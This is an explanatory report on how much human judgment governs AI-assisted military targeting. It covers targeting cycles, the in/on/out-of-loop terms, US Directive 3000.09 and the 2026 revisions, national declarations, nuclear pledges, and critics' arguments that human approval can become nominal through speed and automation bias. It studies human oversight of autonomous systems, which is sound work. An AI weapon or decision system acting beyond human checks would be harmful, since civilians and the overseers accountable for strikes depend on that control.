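# How much human involvement there is in military AI systems, and how anyone can tell

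## Where a person can decide in an AI-assisted attack

Human involvement in military AI means the part people play in deciding whom and what an armed force attacks when it uses artificial intelligence. Armed forces also use AI for supply, maintenance and forecasting, but the argument over human involvement is mostly about targeting. Targeting AI includes software that helps staff find and rank targets, and weapons that can pick out a target after launch. Journalists and researchers have reported its use in Gaza, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the war in Iran.

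An attack takes several decisions, made by different people and sometimes days apart. Someone can make one of them and have no part in the rest, so the usual assurance from armed forces that a human still makes the decision may cover only one of them.

### Six decisions about one truck

Military doctrine places each attack within a targeting cycle, and models of the cycle vary between armed forces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses published doctrine, including American, NATO and Australian manuals, into four phases. Staff first set the aims, then find targets and choose the means of attacking them, then carry out the mission, and finally assess the result.

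To see where people can make decisions, suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire on a town it holds. The rockets come from a truck-mounted launcher, and between firings its crew hides the truck in a barn near a village.

Before anyone knows about the barn, headquarters *sets the rules*. A commander decides whether rocket launchers are worth attacking, who may authorise a strike close to houses, and how much expected civilian harm would rule a strike out. These choices govern every later attack on a launcher in the area. They are easy to overlook because the people making them have no particular truck in mind.

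Then somebody *nominates* the truck. An analyst might notice tyre tracks and a long tarpaulin in drone footage, or a program might rank the barn fourteenth on a list because its imagery and radio traffic resemble those of earlier launch sites. Other people then *check* the nomination. A second analyst reviews the footage to see whether the object under the tarpaulin could be a seed drill, while colleagues work out who lives within reach of the blast and which munition would endanger them least. An officer with the necessary authority then *approves* the strike, probably relying on a file that other people or software put together.

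Some hours later a crew *launches* a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target. The crew might instead look again, see the barn doors open and the truck gone, and decide not to launch. If the drone keeps its radio link and sends back a usable picture, its operator can still *abort* the strike, for example because a family has walked into the farmyard. Many missiles have no such link, so nobody can call them off after launch.

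Blanchard and Bruun point out that in real operations the phases overlap, and an attack can return to an earlier one. If the truck moves, somebody has to find and check it again, perhaps with only minutes to do it. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. So "a human decided" could refer to the analyst who spent an afternoon on the footage, the officer who spent half a minute on the file, or only the commander who wrote the rules.

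### Software that advises, weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people, who then decide whether to act. In the truck example, it could help at nearly every point: propose the barn, forecast where the launcher will go next, estimate the blast damage, suggest a munition, and judge from new images whether the strike worked. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that using such systems to help set a campaign's overall aims was still more an aspiration than a practice.

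An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It operates only in the third phase of the cycle, but there it takes over most of what people did in the story above. The army would give it a target profile (the shape, heat or radar signature of a rocket launcher), an area and a time limit, and the weapon would strike whatever matched. No person would nominate the truck in the barn, check it or approve an attack on it. People make those decisions in advance and in general form. They also make their legal judgment in advance, so it can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. For example, a field that was empty at noon may have a harvest crew in it by two. Such a weapon does not need AI, and some classifications include landmines.

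Suppose the object under the tarpaulin is actually a seed drill, and both systems use the same faulty recognition software. The autonomous weapon finds a match and strikes, killing the farmer. The decision-support system finds the same match and puts the barn on a list, and the farmer is killed only if people believe the list and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct for the weapon and indirect for the decision-support system.

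The people along the indirect route are a safeguard that the direct route lacks, but how well it works depends on what they do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard. Speed also weakens it, because staff who work through targets faster have less time for each and may strike before better information arrives. In the worst case, according to Blanchard and Bruun, the operator passively approves whatever comes up, and the software in effect becomes an autonomous weapon. This is nominal approval, which is given formally but with little or no independent checking.

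Autonomous weapons and decision-support software therefore need different remedies. An autonomous weapon needs limits on the kinds of target it can attack and on where and for how long it can operate, as well as a means of stopping it. Users of decision-support software need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore it. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, because engineers in some experimental programmes have connected decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that it automatically cues a weapon for the person at the controls.

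### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for where a person can decide is the "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, a person can neither approve attacks nor stop them once the weapon is active. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) sorted existing weapons this way in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

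Their oldest example of a human in the loop is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew chose a ship and fired at it, and after 400 metres the torpedo began to home in on the noise of the propeller. Their example of a human out of the loop is the Israeli Harpy drone, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars. The people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit.

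The terms describe the relationship between a person and a machine, however sophisticated the machine is. Even a landmine, which uses a simple mechanical switch, leaves the human out of the loop. The terms are only useful when applied to a specific task, because a drone can fly itself and still need a person's approval to fire.

The same weapon can switch between these arrangements. The Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode, which use the same launcher, radar and crew. In manual mode, the system detects and selects an incoming target, but a human operator must engage it. This puts the operator in the loop, and until the moment of firing the Patriot works much like decision-support software. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target itself while the operator supervises, which puts the operator on the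 loop. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's role can depend more on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the orders governing its use than on anything intrinsic to the machine.

Being on the loop can also give a person less control than it seems to. Armed forces use supervised modes because missiles and rockets arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz warn that, for the same reason, controllers may be unable to stop a wrong engagement before it happens, though they can shut the system down afterwards.

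A person in the loop may still depend on a computer for information about the target. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot decides to fire based on what a computer reports from radar and other signals, together with a general sense of the situation. Few people would deny that the pilot is in the loop, but the loop terms don't cover whether the pilot can catch the computer's mistake.

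### The three American categories

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The most widely used definitions are the US military's, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Category | What the directive means by it | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
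| Semi-autonomous | The weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages by itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Once active, the weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator | Out of the loop, or on it |

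The last two rows overlap because the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, not as a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, such as the Patriot, also counts as autonomous.

The match with the loop terms is also rough because the American line depends on who selected the target, and that selection may happen well before anything explodes. The directive classes a "fire and forget" missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, can detect only the targets they chose. The category therefore depends partly on how people use the missile, not only on its design.

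Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. An operator could therefore select three launchers parked behind a barn and send a semi-autonomous weapon after them, but a weapon that hunts for any launcher of that type in the valley is autonomous. The boundary is less clear when the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is uncertain whether the operator's original choice still covers what they hit.

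The directive requires weapons in every category to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean a person must approve each attack. Horowitz, who by 2023 was running the Pentagon office responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude a program that only recommends targets.

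These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline has passed, and no new version appears to be public.

### Policy, design and practice

Claims about human involvement rest on three kinds of evidence. Policy is what laws, directives and orders require people to do. Design is what a system can do as built, with or without a person. Practice is what operators did in a given attack. People arguing about military AI often cite evidence of one kind as if it proved something about another.

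Anduril's Altius drones show how much more autonomous a weapon can be in design than in use. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril, the American company that makes it, has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". Judged by design alone, it could be considered an autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call once the drone has identified a possible target, which would make it semi-autonomous in use. This account comes from the company that sells the drone, and one interview is not enough to establish what crews do under fire.

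Any weapon with a mode switch has the same gap between design and practice. A Patriot battery's specification lists both modes but cannot show which one the crew was using when it fired. Scharre and Horowitz made a similar point about homing missiles, urging analysts to study the doctrine and procedures for using a weapon as well as its technical specifications.

Policy is also a poor guide to what a machine can do. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. For those weapons, a new order would be enough to remove the person. Policy doesn't reliably show what people do in practice, either. An order that an officer must approve every strike is evidence that the officer should have looked at the file on the barn, and perhaps that a signature exists. It does not show how long the officer looked or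 whether anyone went back to the footage.

Evidence of practice comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it too is of limited use for judging what happens under other conditions. If logs showed that crews had checked every target carefully in March, that would be weak evidence about April, when the same unit might have ten times as many targets and a new commander.

Evidence about a weapon's design can at least rule out some claims. If a munition has no radio link after launch, nobody could have aborted it in flight, whatever the manual required.

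## The official view: people make the decisions

Governments that use AI in targeting usually say that software gathers and sorts the information and people decide what to attack. During the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as well as on what to spare and when to fire. He added that AI tools can finish in seconds some work that used to take hours or even days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens with his statement.

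Cooper was describing practice and promising that it would continue. One sentence from a commander during a war is weak evidence of what his staff did, but there are good reasons to think officers want to keep making these decisions themselves.

### Why commanders might want to keep control

Part of the reason is self-interest. A weapon that attacks the wrong thing may kill the soldiers who launched it or waste a munition they can't replace. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces after an accident, and that an enemy who knew this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego was arguing against a rushed change to the rules, but these risks also give an armed force reason to want weapons that do what it intends. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision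 of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first.

This is a strong argument for predictable weapons but a weaker one for human approval. Crews switch a Patriot battery to auto-fire when a person would be too slow. Commanders acting out of self-interest will keep a person in the loop only while they think the person improves the result.

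The law gives officers another reason to pay attention, because they may have to answer for a strike. The laws of war require the people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions and call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can court-martial a program, and a Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But the law can also hold someone responsible who barely glanced at the file, so knowing who is responsible for a strike doesn't tell us how much that person checked.

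Officials and their defenders also stress how many people handle a target. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in the Iran campaign, although AI changed how people exercised it. In the earlier example of the launcher in the barn, a mistaken nomination would have to get past a second analyst, the staff estimating the blast and the approving officer, and each might spot a different problem. Someone interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* described ordinary planning staffs as a complex group with built-in checks and balances. He was warning that software may weigh the same factors as the staff, but that it is almost impossible for anyone to see how it reached its answer.

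Cooper also argues that software saves analysts time. If it can find every earlier picture of the barn in seconds, an analyst can spend the afternoon studying the pictures instead of searching for them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using a targeting platform called Maven Smart System, did with a team of 20 what had required 2,000 people in 2003.

That figure supports the claim about speed, but it fits less well with the claim that many people are involved. A headcount doesn't show what the corps lost by doing without the other 1,980 people. It lost little if they had mostly been copying coordinates between systems, but it lost a check on mistakes if some of them had been noticing when the coordinates belonged to a clinic.

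American officials often add that their rivals are less careful. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, once deputy head of the command that plans the Army's future weapons, told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Even if he is right about their aims, the comparison makes the American promise less secure, because a country that keeps people in control for its own reasons may stop if it decides that doing so is losing it the war. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy must consider what adversaries bring to the battlefield, because the United States will have to respond.

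### What ten governments have declared

Almost every government with a position on the subject endorses some human role. All ten countries in the table below belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members agreed in 2019 on guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One principle is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Russia and the United States could both accept this because it does not specify what the responsible person has to do.

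National wording is often just as flexible. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The standard comes from Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for AI. A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control. That term has several definitions, but it requires people to have enough information, time and power to shape and stop an attack. The British version relies on "context-appropriate human involvement" to achieve this. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. In each case, much depends on who decides what is appropriate, which is usually the armed force itself.

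China's wording is firmer but applies to very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China called some autonomous weapons "unacceptable" and listed their features, which include lethality, no human control during the whole task, no means of stopping the weapon, and an ability to evolve by learning. A weapon with an off switch seems to escape the definition. China accepted highly autonomous weapons if they stayed under human control, including the ability for people to suspend them at any time, which describes a person on the loop.

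Russia said at the same talks in 2022 that people should be able to intervene, but that each state should choose its own form of human control. Australia's 2019 paper describes a "system of control" with many steps, from legal review and design through training to mission orders. This is a reasonable account of how armed forces govern weapons, but it also means that a person can exercise the required control long before anyone finds a target.

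In 2024, responding to reports about its targeting in Gaza, the Israeli military said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target identified by its decision-support software meets the legal and military criteria. This comes closer than most countries' official wording to requiring a human check in every case, but the claim comes from a press statement, and the orders themselves are unpublished.

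Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea have all endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. South Korea also hosted the 2024 summit that produced the *Blueprint for Action*, which calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI.

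| Country | Declared standard | Document and date | Does the wording require a person to approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | No |
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 | No |
| Australia | A "system of control" from design to use | Paper for UN talks, 2019 | No |
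| Israel | Analysts independently check targets that software identifies | Military statement, 2024 | It requires a check of each such target, but does not cover weapons that select their own |
| Ukraine | A responsible human chain of command | Political Declaration, 2023 | No |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Paper for UN talks, 2022 | No |
| China | Human control, including the power to suspend the weapon | Paper for UN talks, 2022 | No |
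| Turkey | A responsible human chain of command | Political Declaration, 2023 | No |
| India | Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons | UN guiding principles, 2019 | No |
| South Korea | "Appropriate human involvement" | *Blueprint for Action*, 2024 | No |

Some entries in the table are more binding than others. An American directive governs what the Pentagon's own staff may develop and field, while the declaration that Ukraine and Turkey endorsed is only a political commitment. Armed forces may also be under stricter internal orders, such as rules of engagement, which governments rarely publish. A "no" in the last column therefore means only that the public wording would allow an attack without individual approval.

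### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Officials often cite the American directive as a guarantee. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and the current one dates from 25 January 2023. Horowitz told Breaking Defense at the time that the revision was "not a major policy change" and mainly clarified the language.

Most of the directive is about building weapons that behave as expected. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The weapons must stay within the limits of time and place that commanders set, and if they can't, they must end the engagement or seek further instructions from an operator. They must also resist tampering. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military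 need.

Some weapons don't need senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version of the directive added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst it interviewed, thought this had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or about specific weapons under review.

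The directive never clearly defines its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The vagueness can be defended, because the right amount of judgment for shooting down a rocket over the sea may be far too little for attacking a truck in a village. A fixed rule would either cripple the rocket defence or permit too much in the village. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

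The directive does not require a person to be in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025) wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, to correct this belief, which he attributes to Pentagon officials among others. An article from the National Defense University, which educates senior American officers, makes a similar mistake when it says the directive requires human involvement in every operational engagement by AI-based systems.

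The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June 2026 said the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when American forces use autonomous capabilities. In the strict sense of the term, that misdescribes the directive, which allows for autonomous weapons, and it is hard to reconcile with the Patriot's auto-fire mode. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch a weapon on. That is probably true, but by that standard a landmine also has a human in the loop, because a person decides to lay it.

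The same official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but didn't say which decisions are critical. This could mean that a human must decide whether to send a swarm into a valley but need not approve each vehicle it hits.

The directive also seems to leave out programs that only recommend targets, even if their recommendations lead to most of the strikes in a campaign. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it would also subject much ordinary staff software to rules written for weapons such as missiles, unless the definition carefully excluded it.

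### The American rules in 2026

Three documents changed American policy in the first half of 2026, and all of them encouraged faster use of AI. In January Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that the strategy aims at what it calls "Military AI Dominance" and assumes that advantage in future wars will depend largely on building advanced algorithms into military decision-making.

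Hegseth's January order also required companies to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, an American AI company, after it refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Buying models from several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own restrictions, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. That leaves the limits the government sets through the law, its contracts and its operational rules. Defenders of the official view would say that elected leaders and their officers ought to decide how the country fights, but the change removes a check that did not depend on the Pentagon's own reading of "appropriate".

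In April the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June. Doctrine guides staff through the targeting cycle, so revising it could affect far more attacks than revising the weapons directive. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarised Bloomberg's report for La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin. In his account, current procedures assume that a human operator starts each action, whereas the new text envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps while a person supervises.

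How much this changes depends on which steps AI initiates. Suppose software notices the tarpaulin in the barn, turns a drone's camera towards it and opens a target file before anyone asks. AI has started the process, but a person could still check the file and approve or refuse the strike. If the software could also launch the munition unless somebody objected within ten seconds, the person would be on the loop for the attack itself. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post for a software company, quotes the doctrine as referring to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that the doctrine has ended the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words don't establish that, because "actions" need not mean strikes.

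According to the same post, the doctrine warns that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that staff should not rely too much on its output without human oversight. The post is a second-hand source, and the only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. Amoussou reports that an official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. Both statements could be true even if the doctrine gives software a much larger part in deciding which targets reach a commander.

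President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered a new Directive 3000.09, on 5 June. The memorandum lists "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" among its aims, but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable for them. The new directive must respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A system would meet that definition if a supervisor could step in after something went wrong. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, and its only reference to human oversight is an accusation that competitors neglect it.

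The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The update could preserve the existing safeguards, since the memorandum does not order their removal. It could also shorten the reviews or widen the exemptions without changing the phrase about human judgment, and the department could then truthfully say that its standard had not changed. Gallego had asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the update would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians, including from bad recommendations by decision-support software. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him later that month.

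Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use the weapons. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and it should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo Vincent obtained sets dates for choosing a commander and creating careers in robotics, and describes the command's mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly and at scale. The Pentagon is therefore preparing to expand these forces just as the rules for how much they may decide by themselves are due for revision.

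### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made their firmest promises about nuclear weapons, where speed matters less than avoiding a mistake. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

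The American, British and French wording also covers actions that *inform* the decision, while the agreement between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself. The difference matters because a leader could personally order a launch based on a false warning from a computer. A bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 has a similar limit. According to the Arms Control Association, it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

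Even these promises depend on documents that a government can withdraw. In 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance under National Security Memorandum 25 that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from critical steps in a nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which as written includes the prohibition. Nothing suggests that the Trump administration intends to hand nuclear decisions to software, and a classified annex to NSPM-11 may address the subject. Congress also declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That declaration is still law, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty for ignoring it.

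## The critics' view, and the view that approval is the wrong test

Critics of military AI may accept that an officer approves every strike in a campaign, but they doubt that the officer controls any of them, because they see each approval as nominal. A writer for Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine that favours military restraint, describes the humans in such a process as "laundering algorithmic decisions". Just Security warned in July 2026 that human oversight risks becoming "a procedural formality".

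Witnesses told a US House of Representatives hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's (2026) Military Times report, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses at the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Feldstein had already written in May that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians, in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy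 and America's AI War* (2026).

### How approval could become empty

Pieced together from several critics, the argument has four premises:

1. Software proposes targets faster than people can check them.
2. The people who check see mostly what the software shows them.
3. Refusing a target costs a reviewer more than accepting it.
4. Whatever an armed force gets used to doing becomes its standard for what is acceptable.

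If the first three claims are true, reviewers will approve most of what reaches them, whether it is right or wrong. The fourth explains why the problem would last.

The first premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose ten reviewers work eight-hour shifts and share 400 nominations a day, which gives them twelve minutes for each. New software then raises the number to 1,600, and the force halves the team because the software saves labour. Each nomination now gets ninety seconds. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes an even tighter workflow, in which staff must process thousands of outputs and exercise judgment in seconds. But a few seconds may be enough for the approving officer if an analyst has already spent an afternoon on the footage, so higher volume causes the harm critics fear only if the earlier checks have shrunk too.

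Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, backs a call from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, for a moratorium on AI-based targeting. It also urges limiting the speed and scale of these systems to what their users can mentally handle, a limit that would apply even to software that was usually right.

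More time would not help a reviewer who had no other information to consult. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that operators often lack the information they would need to contest what a system tells them. Their example is a Patriot battery in Iraq that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 after the system mistook it for an Iraqi radar-homing missile. The crew were in the loop, since they made the final launch decision, but they lacked the information to judge whether the system was right. Bode and Huelss also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly doubted a computer's report of a nuclear attack. His case shows that people can overrule a machine, but it would be risky to rely on every operator to do the same.

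A bill in Congress, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would address the problem of dependence by making commanders verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July. Its other main requirement is looser. Lethal uses of these weapons must be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" means that oversight alone seems to be enough. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) observes that legislators often call for a human in the loop, as this bill does, and argues for meaningful human control instead.

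A second source doesn't guarantee that a target is correct either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI had nominated the target. Any count of the mistakes people make with AI therefore needs to be compared with the number they make without it.

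The third premise, about the consequences of refusing, has the least evidence, though it is plausible. An officer who refuses to strike the barn may have to explain the next day why a launcher inside it fired on the town, while one who wrongly approves the strike can point to the file and the software. Refusing also requires a reason, which the officer may not have time to find, whereas approving takes only a click. Just Security adds that people who keep deferring to software may lose the expertise and confidence to question it. Automation bias, which researchers have tested in experiments, also encourages deference. But an armed force can make approval risky for officers too, by investigating bad strikes and disciplining whoever signed for them. Whether officers have more to fear from refusing or approving probably varies between armies, and perhaps between months of the same war.

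The fourth premise is Bode and Huelss's main argument. While diplomats in Geneva debate what the norm of human control should be, engineers, testers and crews create their own through everyday practice, usually without putting it into words. Bode and Huelss think that armed forces have already learned from decades of using air-defence systems how little control is acceptable, which makes a stricter standard harder to introduce. They compare this to armed drones, which appear to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. The comparison shows that practice can loosen a norm, but this isn't inevitable. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the military had given the system too much autonomy.

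### Control before the final click

Some military writers agree with the critics that an operator's final click to confirm a target may be worthless, and conclude that people should stop treating it as the test of human involvement. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical mission in which the commander has already set the area, the rules of engagement, the characteristics of a permitted target, how confident the software must be, and when to abort. The operator who has to confirm a target may have been awake for 18 hours and have only seconds to respond under fire. According to the essay, "The click may reassure the public. It may also become a ritual." The essay allows that final approval will sometimes be essential, but places most of the human judgment in the choices that shaped the mission.

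This view has an advantage over relying on approval. If the commander rules out any strike within 500 metres of a house, and the weapon reliably follows that rule, it protects the house however tired the operator is. The rule also applies to attacks that nobody has time to review properly.

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, made a related argument about ordinary operations in 2019. She argued that control over an attack is spread across the whole targeting process, and questioned how much of it even a fighter pilot has. A pilot who bombs a building at given coordinates may not have found the building, checked who was inside or chosen the bomb. Anyone who looked only at the pilot would miss most of the human involvement. Bode and Huelss cite her point about the fighter jet more pessimistically, as a sign that armed forces compromised human control long before AI. Which view is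 right about a given strike depends on whether the other people involved did their jobs properly.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a new standard built on this wider view. They think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and "a micro-management approach". Military doctrine distinguishes control, which is mostly about carrying out orders, from command, which includes responsibility, authority and accountability. Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", in which a leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. A commander might tell a platoon to stop the rocket fire by nightfall without harming the village, and let the platoon decide whether to ambush the truck or block the road. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people's role moves towards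 this kind of command as machines become more autonomous.

Mission command works among people because a subordinate understands what the order is for. If the platoon found a wedding party in the barn, it would hold its fire even if the order didn't mention weddings, whereas a weapon with a target profile would strike unless somebody had anticipated the wedding or was watching. For several principles of mission command, Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet them, depending on the context. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a description of what commanders owe their forces than as a reason to treat a machine like a platoon.

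In 2025 the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons also asked governments whether control has to be direct, and negotiators now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025) responded that it and Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded, have consistently called for meaningful human control.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that these two positions are compatible. In his view, even a weapon that nobody can stop after launch can be under meaningful human control if people limit where and how it operates and tie its use to a specific human decision. He compares it to an office thermostat that someone sets to 72°F and that then runs the heating without further input. Suppose a colleague who falls ill in the cold visits, and the room is too cold because nobody thought to change the setting. The person who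 set the thermostat has failed the colleague but was still in control of it. Wood calls some stricter definitions of meaningful control "bans in disguise" because no fully autonomous weapon could meet them.

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems that users offload it onto. On this view, an autonomous weapon can reflect human will more than a system that only gives advice, which reverses the usual ranking. A drone limited to attacking rocket launchers in an empty valley for one hour may extend its commander's will quite faithfully. An officer who accepts a list of targets without reading it has arguably handed over the decision, even though a person approved every name. Wood agrees with the critics that someone can press the button and still lack the understanding needed for control.

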